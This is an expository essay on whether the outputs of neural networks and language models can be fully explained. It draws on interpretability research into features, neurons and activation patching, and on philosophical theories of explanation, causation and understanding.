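# Whether the outputs of advanced AI systems can be fully explained, and what counts as an explanation

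## What is being explained, and what "fully" could mean

Most AI systems that answer questions, write programs or prove theorems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them example by example until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Developers write this procedure and can read every weight, but they do not design the method the trained network uses to reach an answer, and they usually cannot say what that method is.

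Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can close that gap and fully explain such a system's outputs. Some of the disagreement concerns facts about networks, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "explain" and "fully". A single output is enough to show how these meanings differ.

### How one output arises

A language model is a neural network that continues text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes repeatedly asking the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman. After giving his date of birth and the word "in", the model nearly always continued with "Queens, New York".

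To get there, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers set during training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes something from the current list at every position in the text and adds the result to that list. Layers contain two kinds of components. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the position after "in" can draw on "Feynman" and "born". MLP blocks work on one position at a time and consist of neurons.

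A neuron is a unit that uses its weights to combine the numbers coming into it and puts out one number, called its activation. "Activation" is also the general word for any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. In the language models that Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the product to the running list. It therefore moves the running list far in its own direction when it is strongly active, and not at all when it is inactive.

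After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. High temperatures make the probabilities more even, and as $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches one. A selection rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next token.

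In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat the model as ending at the probability distribution. Everything around it, including the selection rule, any tools and any further models, belongs to the system. This distinction helps specify the explanandum, the thing to be explained, precisely enough for an answer to be right or wrong. Why "Queens" got a high probability is a question about the model, but explaining why the text contains "Queens" also involves the rest of the system, and if the selection rule draws tokens at random, part of the answer is chance.

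### A complete record, and what is missing from it

Nothing in this process is hidden from the person who runs it. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its weights to produce each token, so a record of the arithmetic behind one token contains billions of multiplications, all of which the operator could save.

Replaying the record exactly is harder than it sounds. Thinking Machines Lab ran the Feynman prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, which should give the same text every time, and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Rounding caused the differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. Servers process many users'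 requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The researchers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team has since cut the slowdown to about 34 percent, and describes exact replay as a tractable engineering problem. Changing the hardware makes results differ again, because different chips add numbers in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, and got bit-identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips in all seven of their test cases. They used existing code for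 attention, so their guarantee does not yet cover a whole model. They intend the work partly for auditors, since finance, healthcare and law need to replay a model's exact response.

Anyone who has the weights can, with some care, reproduce the record of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" of an output, and note that it amounts to a formal proof, because a trace of the network $f$ running on input $x$ proves that $f(x) = y$. They also think it is usually a poor explanation, neither concise nor illuminating.

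The eight odd runs show why. Their records contain the entire cause of "New York City", spread across an enormous number of slightly different sums. A person wants to be told that two continuations were almost tied and that the number of other people using the server determined which one was produced. (Near-ties are the usual cause. According to an earlier analysis that Cooper and colleagues cite, the top two tokens differ by a fraction of a percent where runs diverge.) That account takes one sentence and leaves out nearly everything in the record. The record lists billions of products in the same format whatever the output, and it doesn't mark the few that would have changed the word if they had been different.

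Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made the same complaint about image classifiers and Go programs. Researchers have every weight and can compute any internal quantity, yet nobody they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) goes further and argues that an explanation does not require weights and activations. Its example is LIME, a popular technique that deliberately avoids looking inside the model. Whether such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, is a separate question, which the paper concedes is contentious.

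### Four questions in one

Someone who asks why the model wrote "Queens" may want any of four things.

They may want to know why the model gave one output rather than another. That question has no definite answer unless they specify the alternative, because the explanation depends on it. Explaining "Queens rather than Brooklyn" requires identifying whatever in the network carries the fact about Feynman. Explaining "Queens rather than New York City" requires identifying whatever governs how much detail the model gives, and in eight cases out of a thousand it requires citing the server load.

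Or they may want to know how the model computes outputs of this kind, birthplaces in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces two separate lines of research to this split, one asking why a model made a particular decision and the other how it solves a general class of problems. The second line is called mechanistic interpretability, and it explains a network's behaviour by finding its internal causes. Its best-known success is explaining how a small network performed modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division). The network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which the researchers understood only in retrospect.

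An explanation can also cover why training produced a model that behaves as it does. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) describes a method that logs every change to the weights during training. Researchers can then split an activation into contributions from individual training steps and find the examples that influenced it most. The method did not cover transformers, the design behind today's language models. Lillicrap and Kording expect more from studying training than from dissecting finished networks, because fewer than 100 lines of code can define an image recogniser that ends up with millions of weights.

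Last, they may only want to know whether the answer is correct. They can check that in a biography without examining the network. Correctness also doesn't explain the output. Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so both continuations are true, and their truth cannot explain why the model produced one rather than the other. A model can also be right for a bad reason. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine an AI system that recommends a stock. Its good track record gives the investor some reason to believe the recommendation but doesn't explain why the stock should rise.

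### The units of an explanation

An explanation shorter than the record needs larger units than multiplications. The usual candidate is the feature, a property of the input or of the model's processing that some part of the activations represents, such as that the text is in French or that a person's birthplace comes next. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use "feature" for the part of the activations that does the representing. Mixing up these meanings confuses the question of what a model represents with the question of where it represents it. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. One circuit might bring "Feynman" forward to the final position, and another might turn the name into a place.

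It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. Early work suggested otherwise. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, an arrangement they call superposition. The standard remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network whose training teaches it to split the first one's activations into features. It approximates a list of activations $x$ as a weighted sum of entries from a long learned dictionary,

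$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is the direction belonging to one candidate feature, and training keeps nearly all the strengths $f_i$ at zero for any given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that this builds in a theory, since the tool presupposes that features are sparse and add up linearly. Whoever reads its output is also studying an approximation of the network.

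Since October 2026 researchers have again been arguing over whether the detour is necessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire that he labels a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) also find that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

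*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), instead measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. Across 23 open models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. This finding and the original one can both be true. If so, the individual parts of a big model are fairly readable, but there are a great many of them to read for each token.

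### Three senses of "fully"

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. A "full explanation" could mean either of these, or the record.

The weakest standard for a full explanation is a complete record of every step in the computation. Any network trivially meets this standard, given enough storage and a fixed order of addition.

A complete local explanation would state every cause of one output in terms a person can follow. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) explains that this requires describing both what happens at each stage of the network and how the stages combine across depth to produce the output. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. With ten relevant components in each of forty layers, there are $10^{40}$ routes from input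 to output. The paper calls the problem intractable so far.

The requirements "every cause" and "can follow" also conflict, because listing every influence just reproduces the record, while dropping the small ones leaves out some causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. Williams and colleagues argue that no single level of description is the correct one, just as biologists may study an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them. If they are right, anyone who claims to have explained an output completely has to state a level of description and a margin of error, and two people who disagree about the claim may simply have different margins in mind.

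The most demanding sense is a complete global explanation, which does the same for every input. It need not be longer than a local one. The Fourier account of modular addition uses a few lines of mathematics to cover every sum the small network can receive. Researchers disagree about whether such a compact explanation exists for a system that handles law, chemistry and small talk. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to never lose despite 255,168 possible games, with Go, where nobody has found a short list of rules for playing at that standard.

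There are three main views on complete local and complete global explanations. The first is that they are attainable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without offering an argument, that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. The second is that they are impossible. Lillicrap and Kording suspected this might be true for networks trained on complex tasks, and theorists have since offered impossibility theorems. The third is that nobody needs them, which is at least close to how two prominent teams now work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's team as turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar move by Anthropic's team away from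 fully understanding networks.

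## Explanation as knowing what would have changed the output

A person can read a complete and accurate record of a network's arithmetic and still not know why the model wrote "Queens". Philosophers of science distinguish such descriptions from explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species perfectly without explaining anything a biologist wants explained. Since the 1940s, philosophers have given several accounts of what such a description lacks. In the account that best suits neural networks, an explanation contains information about how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. This account arose from problems with an older, simpler one.

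### From laws to causes

On Carl Hempel's older covering-law account, explaining an event means deriving it logically from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the derivation needs. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of the Sun and Mars, and Mars's present position and velocity together entail where Mars will be next year, so they explain its position then. For events that involve chance, Hempel required only that the premises make the event highly probable. In both cases, the explanation shows that the event was to be expected.

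The record of a neural network nearly fits this pattern. The weights serve as the laws (though they aren't laws of nature), the input supplies the conditions, and the output follows from both. If Hempel were right, the record would be about as good as an explanation can be.

The best-known objection to Hempel's account of explanation is the flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length in the same way. That derivation meets all of Hempel's conditions too, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall.

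Another counterexample, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, concerns a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so it follows that he won't, but the pills aren't the reason. Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". The network's record is full of them too, since most of its billions of products could have been slightly different without changing the word.

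Salmon thought both cases failed because an explanation has to cite causes. The shadow doesn't cause the pole, since the pole causes the shadow, and the pills don't cause the man's failure to get pregnant. Salmon first tried to define causation statistically, but different causal structures can produce the same correlations. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can be correlated in the same way as when B causes both A and C. Later he looked for physical processes that can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, whereas a dent in a moving shadow disappears unless somebody keeps making it.

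David Lewis, who did much to revive interest in counterfactuals in the 1970s, held in a 1986 essay that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. How much information to give, and about which part of that history, depends on what the person asking wants to know. For a neural network, the record contains every step inside the model that led to the output, but it is hard to tell which of those steps mattered.

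### Interventions and what-if questions

James Woodward's answer to that difficulty is the one that most resembles what interpretability researchers do. He developed it fully in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, but an earlier paper contains the core. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, discusses the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Its strength at distance $r$ is

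$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Physicists derive this from Coulomb's law, so Hempel would have accepted it as an explanation. Woodward locates its value elsewhere. Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. The same method of calculation gives the field for a wire coiled into a solenoid, and it shows that copper and iron wires with the same charge would produce the same field. In his phrase, the explanation answers "what if things had been different" questions. He takes a range of such answers to be enough for an explanation, whether or not it cites a law.

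The answers to these questions are counterfactuals, statements of what would have happened had something been different, and counterfactuals need careful handling. A barometer falls before a storm. In one ordinary sense, if the barometer hadn't fallen there would have been no storm, because the air pressure would have stayed high. But nobody can prevent a storm by holding the needle up. Woodward therefore counts only counterfactuals about interventions. An intervention is a change made to one variable from outside, so that any effect must run through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention $I$ on a variable $X$, made in order to find out whether $X$ affects $Y$:

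1. $I$ alone sets the value of $X$, so the usual causes of $X$ no longer affect it.
2. $I$ doesn't affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$.
3. Nothing that causes $I$ affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
4. $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, except those on the path that runs from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

Giving patients a drug breaks the second condition if the act of treating them has a placebo effect. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the barometer's needle breaks the third. All four conditions use causal words, so they can't reduce causation to something else. The test still isn't circular, because an experimenter can check the conditions without already knowing whether $X$ affects $Y$.

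The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X = x)$ for setting a variable to a value rather than observing it at that value. The probability of a storm is high given a low barometer reading, but given $do(\text{low reading})$ it is the ordinary probability of a storm. The same distinction matters inside a neural network. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read off from the activations whether, for example, a text is in French. A successful probe shows that the activations carry this information, as a barometer carries information about storms, but only an intervention can show whether the rest of the network uses it.

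Woodward calls $X$ a direct cause of $Y$ relative to a set of variables $V$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while further interventions hold every other variable in $V$ fixed at some value. Holding the others fixed matters because effects can cancel. Suppose that raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by six directly, but also raises $Z$, which lowers $Y$ by six. Raising $X$ alone then leaves $Y$ unchanged, but if $Z$ is held fixed, $Y$ rises by six.

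Woodward also requires invariance, meaning that the relationship an explanation relies on must keep holding under at least some interventions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it fails this test because putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. Invariance comes in degrees, as he stressed in later work, and a relationship can hold within one domain and have exceptions outside it. If a claim about how a language model retrieves birthplaces holds for scientists but not for fictional characters, it can still explain the outputs about scientists.

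### Two neurons and an "or"

A very small network shows why a single intervention is sometimes not enough. It copies its input $x$, which is either 0 or 1, to two neurons, and its output $y$ is 1 if at least one of them is on:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad y = h_1 \text{ or } h_2.$$

When the input is 1, both neurons turn on, and so does the output. To decide whether $h_1$ caused this, we can use the "but-for" test from law, under which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. An experimenter can apply the test by switching neurons off.

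| Intervention, with x = 1 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch h1 off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch h2 off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching off $h_1$ alone doesn't change the output, so $h_1$ fails the test, and $h_2$ fails for the same reason. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither neuron matters, even though together they are the only route from input to output. Lewis's original theory doesn't help, because it requires a chain of events from cause to effect in which each depends on the one before, and the output doesn't depend on either neuron alone.

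The remedy is to hold $h_2$ off and then vary $h_1$. The output is now 1 with $h_1$ on and 0 with $h_1$ off, so $h_1$ is a direct cause in Woodward's sense. He was defining what a variable can do in general, however, and the question was about one run. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, gave a definition for single events. Leaving out some technical detail, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if three things are true:

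- $X = x$ and the outcome both happened.
- There is some way of setting other variables under which changing $X$ would change the outcome, while with $X$ at its actual value those settings would leave the outcome as it was, even if the experimenter made only some of them.
- No part of the cause is superfluous.

The neuron $h_1$ qualifies. With $h_2$ set to 0, the output depends on $h_1$, and the third row of the table shows that setting $h_2$ to 0 doesn't change the output as long as $h_1$ stays on. Halpern and Pearl give an example with the same structure. Two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Halpern and Pearl count each match as a cause, which they show by setting the other match to "not lit", contrary to fact.

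Halpern revised the definition because that last step bothered him. In the version that Halpern and Pass now prefer (*Causality Without Causal Models*, 2025), an experimenter may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. In the real run $h_2$ was on, and with $h_2$ held on, $h_1$ makes no difference, so $h_1$ alone is no longer a cause. The cause is $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$ together, and each neuron is part of it. Halpern accepts this consequence in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), noting that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the revised definition.

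The revision still handles backups. If the network is rewired so that $h_2$ comes on only when the input is 1 and $h_1$ is off, an input of 1 turns $h_1$ on, leaves $h_2$ off and gives an output of 1. Switching off $h_1$ alone doesn't change the output, because $h_2$ comes on instead. But under the revision, the experimenter may hold $h_2$ off because it was actually off, and then switching off $h_1$ changes the output to 0. Halpern and Pass make the same point with two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where one rock breaks it and the other would have broken it a moment later. Geneticists keep a backup gene inactive for the same reason when they vary the gene they suspect.

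It may not matter much which definition is right about $h_1$. Everyone agrees on all four rows of the table, which show what would happen under every combination of switches. They disagree about which of these facts makes a neuron a "cause". A researcher can avoid the dispute without leaving anything out by reporting that either neuron is enough to produce the output, and that both must be switched off to stop it.

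The choice of variables has bigger consequences. If nobody has noticed $h_2$, $x$ looks like a direct cause of the output, bypassing $h_1$. Once $h_2$ is included, $x$ has no direct effect. Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal claim is relative to a model, and think the argument should be about which model represents the situation better. For example, a causal model of the Feynman runs that leaves out server load can't account for the rare "New York City" output.

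### What the listener already knows

A cause must meet further conditions to count as an explanation. In the second part of their work, Halpern and Pearl define explanation relative to what a listener knows, which they represent as the set of situations the listener thinks possible. The listener must already accept that the event being explained happened. The proposed explanation must be a fact that would be enough to bring about the event in every one of those situations where the fact holds. It must contain nothing unnecessary, and the listener must consider it possible but not yet know it.

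Their illustration, borrowed from Peter Gärdenfors, is a Mr Johansson who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about asbestos but not about his job needs to hear about the job. Someone who knows about the job needs to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, which is part of the causal model itself. Similarly, a listener who doesn't know how the two-neuron network is wired needs to be told, but one who knows the wiring and sees that the output is on can work out that the input was 1 and both neurons fired, so under the definition there is nothing left to explain.

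Explanations can also be partial. Victoria's trip to the Canary Islands only partly explains her tan, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have used a tanning salon. If the listener, given what they know, assigns a probability of 0.9 to sunshine on the islands, the trip is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. Most claims about large networks are probably of this kind. A circuit accounts for an output in most of the circumstances a listener can't rule out, and it is useful to measure how probable those circumstances are.

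In another of their examples, heavy rain in April kept a forest too wet to burn in May, and lightning set it alight in June. The rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but it didn't cause the forest to burn, because the forest would have burned anyway. In the same way, server load caused the model to write "New York City" rather than "Queens, New York", but it didn't cause the model to give Feynman's birthplace. Philosophers call questions of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive questions.

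This definition is odd when applied to people who run neural networks, because it treats listeners as if they saw every consequence of what they know, and nobody can do that with billions of weights. An operator who has the weights, the input and the record knows, in a sense, every fact about the run. By this definition, no fact inside the model could be news to them, yet operators are the people asking for an explanation.

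### Interventions on a real network

Researchers make interventions of this sort on language models routinely, and three kinds are common.

Ablation is the two-neuron experiment on a larger scale. The researcher picks a component, replaces its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the computation, and compares the new output with the original. The choice of replacement matters because zero may be a value the component never takes, whereas the average removes only what is specific to this input.

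Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another run, which makes it a natural way to answer a contrastive question. To find where a model keeps track of whom a sentence is about, a researcher could run it on "Richard Feynman was born in" and on "Marie Curie was born in", saving the activations of both runs. They would then repeat the Feynman run, copy in one activation from the Curie run, and see how far the answer moves from Queens towards Warsaw. A convenient measure is the gap between the two scores,

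$$D = z_{\text{Queens}} - z_{\text{Warsaw}},$$

and the effect of a patch is the amount by which it lowers $D$. A patch that makes no difference suggests that the component doesn't carry the relevant information, or that another component carries a copy. Researchers can also let a change travel along one route only, holding everything off that route at its recorded value. Halpern and Pass describe the same device for a lender whose decisions depend on an applicant's gender in two ways, through salary and through prejudice about who repays. Holding the lender's view of the applicant's reliability at its actual value isolates the effect through salary.

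Steering adds to an activation instead of replacing it, as ablation and patching do. The researcher chooses a direction $d$ that seems to represent some feature and changes the activation $a$ to $a + \alpha d$. Raising $\alpha$ step by step shows how the output would have changed with increasing amounts of the feature.

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than most things scientists study. A researcher can repeat a run exactly except for one change, as long as the software fixes the order of the additions, whereas a geneticist who disables a gene can't rerun the same animal's life with the gene intact. The researcher can set any activation to any exact value. Woodward's conditions are also easy to meet, because the program overwrites one number and runs the remaining code unchanged. The number's usual causes therefore no longer affect it, and there is no placebo effect.

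This convenience has limits, and the two-neuron network shows one. The input always switches $h_1$ and $h_2$ on or off together, so holding $h_2$ off with $h_1$ on puts the network into a state that no input could produce. The experiment correctly shows what $h_1$ would do in that state, but in a large model, trained only on the states that real text produces, behaviour in an artificial state may be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary ones. Halpern's stricter rule, which keeps other variables at their actual values, therefore looks more attractive here than in the arsonist example.

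The other limit is that researchers can set a neuron's activation exactly but not a feature, such as "the text is in French", which is what people usually want to know about. Researchers have to decide which direction in the activations represents that feature, and pushing along it may disturb other features that share the same neurons. The change could then reach the output by a route that bypasses the feature, which would break Woodward's second condition. This imprecision is one reason several explanations can fit the same experimental results.

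### How the parts work together

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers that includes Carl Craver and William Bechtel, ask for more than a set of causal facts. They observe that biologists explain a phenomenon by looking for its mechanism: the parts, their activities, and the organisation that makes them produce the phenomenon together. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies this approach to neural networks. The parts of a mechanism usually have mechanisms of their own, but the new mechanists let an explanation stop at parts that a field finds unproblematic. On this view, somebody can explain a network's output without explaining how transistors add numbers. The new mechanists also don't require the parts to be the ones specified in the network's design. Rabiza argues that single neurons often make poor units because their arithmetic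 reveals little about what they contribute to the whole.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most work on explainable AI neglects how systems are organised. Their best example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the important parts of an image would have correctly identified the label as a cause, since removing it would have changed the answer. But this doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found the reason inside the model, where some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once they knew this, they could predict how other labels would affect CLIP's answers.

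Kästner and Crook also point out that an explanation can cover all inputs and still miss how the system is organised. A graph of how the output changes on average as one input varies is global in the usual sense, but it doesn't show the system's parts. To find those, they recommend a procedure from the life sciences. Researchers break the behaviour into simpler functions, look for the part that performs each one, test each guess by manipulating the suspected part, and then reconstruct the system from the parts they have found. For the Feynman sentence, the functions might be recognising the person, retrieving the birthplace and settling how much detail to give.

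Woodward could accept all of this as an extension of his own account. Knowing the label's effect lets us answer one what-if question about CLIP, while knowing that some neurons respond to both words and pictures lets us answer many, including questions about labels nobody has tried. Knowing how a system is organised may be valuable simply because it helps with so many such questions. Williams and colleagues mention philosophers who accept explanation by interventions in neuroscience but see no need for mechanisms, and add that much depends on how broadly one defines "mechanism".

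A diagram of a system's parts can tempt people to treat a label as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that sometimes has sound but no picture, although the picture tube works and nobody knows the cause. In their framework, this event has no explanation. Adding a named variable for the unknown cause would give it one, but nobody would have learned anything. Halpern and Pearl suggest that doctors do this when they name a cluster of symptoms and then cite the name as the explanation. Researchers who label a direction in a network "deception" risk the same mistake unless they also predict what changing that direction would do.

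### Listing causes without understanding anything

Suppose a researcher ablates every neuron in a large model, one at a time, while it completes the sentence about Feynman, and records how much each ablation changes the score for "Queens". The result is an enormous list of causes and the sizes of their effects, but nobody will understand how the model works from reading it. This is a problem for the causal account, which says that explaining means citing causes, because the list seems to qualify as an explanation.

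A list of single effects would be a bad account of the causes. For the two-neuron network, it would consist of two zeros. The researcher could add combinations, but forty neurons that are each on or off have more than a trillion. Nobody can list what all of them would do, so the researcher needs a general statement that covers them. "The output is on if at least one copy is on" replaces the whole table for two copies, and would do the same for forty. Woodward asks for generalisations of this kind, which stay true across many interventions, and a list of single effects doesn't contain one.

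A harder version of the objection is that anyone who has the weights can answer any what-if question by making the change and running the model, yet still have no explanation. One can reply that they get each answer by experiment rather than from a general relationship, like a person who measures the field around a wire without knowing Coulomb's law. But the network's equations are a general relationship. They hold under every intervention on the activations, so they do better on the test of invariance than any shorter summary a researcher could write. They also describe how the parts fit together, down to each multiplication.

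Facts about what would have changed the output can't by themselves separate a good explanation from the full set of equations, though they rule out much else, including correlations that no intervention confirms and labels that predict nothing. The remaining difference between the equations and "either copy is enough" is that a person can understand the second and use it to work out new cases without a computer.

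## Explanation as what lets a person understand

Many philosophers hold that an explanation must let someone understand, so its success depends partly on who receives it and what they wanted to know. They therefore think a large network's equations fail as an explanation, because nobody can reason using them.

### Which question, and for whom

An explanation, according to van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

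$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact the person asks about. $X$ is the contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives the person has in mind. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason would count as an answer. People usually leave $X$ and $R$ for the context to supply. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple rather than the pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing it. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that the tissues need oxygen.

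A person who answers "$P_k$ rather than the rest of $X$, because $A$" claims that $P_k$ is true, that the alternatives in $X$ are false, and that $A$ is true and relevant in the way $R$ requires. The question can also be mistaken. If a separate filter blocked a chatbot's reply, "Why did the model refuse?" has a false topic, because the model didn't refuse, and the right response is to correct the question.

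Van Fraassen uses a story to argue that context can reverse the direction of an explanation. A French nobleman tells his guest that he built a tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year, and that its height explains the long shadow on his terrace. That night a housemaid says he had murdered a maid he loved, and had built the tower high enough that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first told her he loved her. In her version the shadow explains the height, reversing the flagpole example. A defender of causal accounts can reply that the nobleman's wish for a shadow came first and caused the height. This is a good reply, but it doesn't answer van Fraassen's main point, because nobody can tell which cause to mention without knowing what the listener wants to know.

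He also ranks answers, though he has less confidence in this part of the theory. Suppose a university rejects Janet, and it admits women at a lower rate than men. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women apply more often to the departments that reject most people. "Janet applied to history" is then a better answer to why she was rejected than "Janet is a woman", because it makes her sex irrelevant.

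The weak point of van Fraassen's account is $R$. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he puts no limits on it. If someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did, and counts only the positions of the planets as relevant, an astrologer's answer qualifies as an explanation. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) defends a more moderate position, in which context decides what the question is but not which answers to it are right. For example, when a rejected loan applicant asks which small changes to the application would have led to approval, facts about the lender's model determine which answers are correct.

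Research on how people explain things to one another mostly supports van Fraassen's picture. The computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed this research for AI developers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and expect one or two causes selected from many. A record of billions of multiplications provides neither the contrast nor the selection. Räz doubts that every explanation needs a contrast, though. If the lender's model is a formula with a few variables, stating the formula fully answers an applicant who asks how it reached its decision. A contrast can also hide what matters. Advice on what to change in the application takes the model for granted, but the applicant's best complaint may be that the lender should have used a different model.

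### A false law that explains

Selecting a few causes already leaves out much of the truth. Some philosophers go further and hold that outright falsehoods can help people understand. Their standard example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

where $P$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature above absolute zero and $R$ a constant (unrelated to van Fraassen's). If a sealed can of gas warms from 20 to 60 degrees Celsius, $T$ goes from 293 to 333 kelvin, and the pressure rises by about 14 percent. The law answers many what-if questions of this kind.

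Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no room and never attract one another. No such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

The constant $a$ accounts for attraction between molecules, and $b$ for the space they occupy. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the two formulas give pressures within half a percent of each other. In one litre at the same temperature, the ideal law gives a pressure about 11 percent higher than the corrected formula does.

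Most people still learn from the simpler law, and Henk de Regt's account of understanding suggests why. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict what a system will do. The theory has to be intelligible for this, but it doesn't have to be true. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The picture behind the gas law meets this test, because we can see without calculating that warmer molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure in a closed can must rise. A large network's equations don't meet it, because nobody can see any of their consequences before doing the arithmetic.

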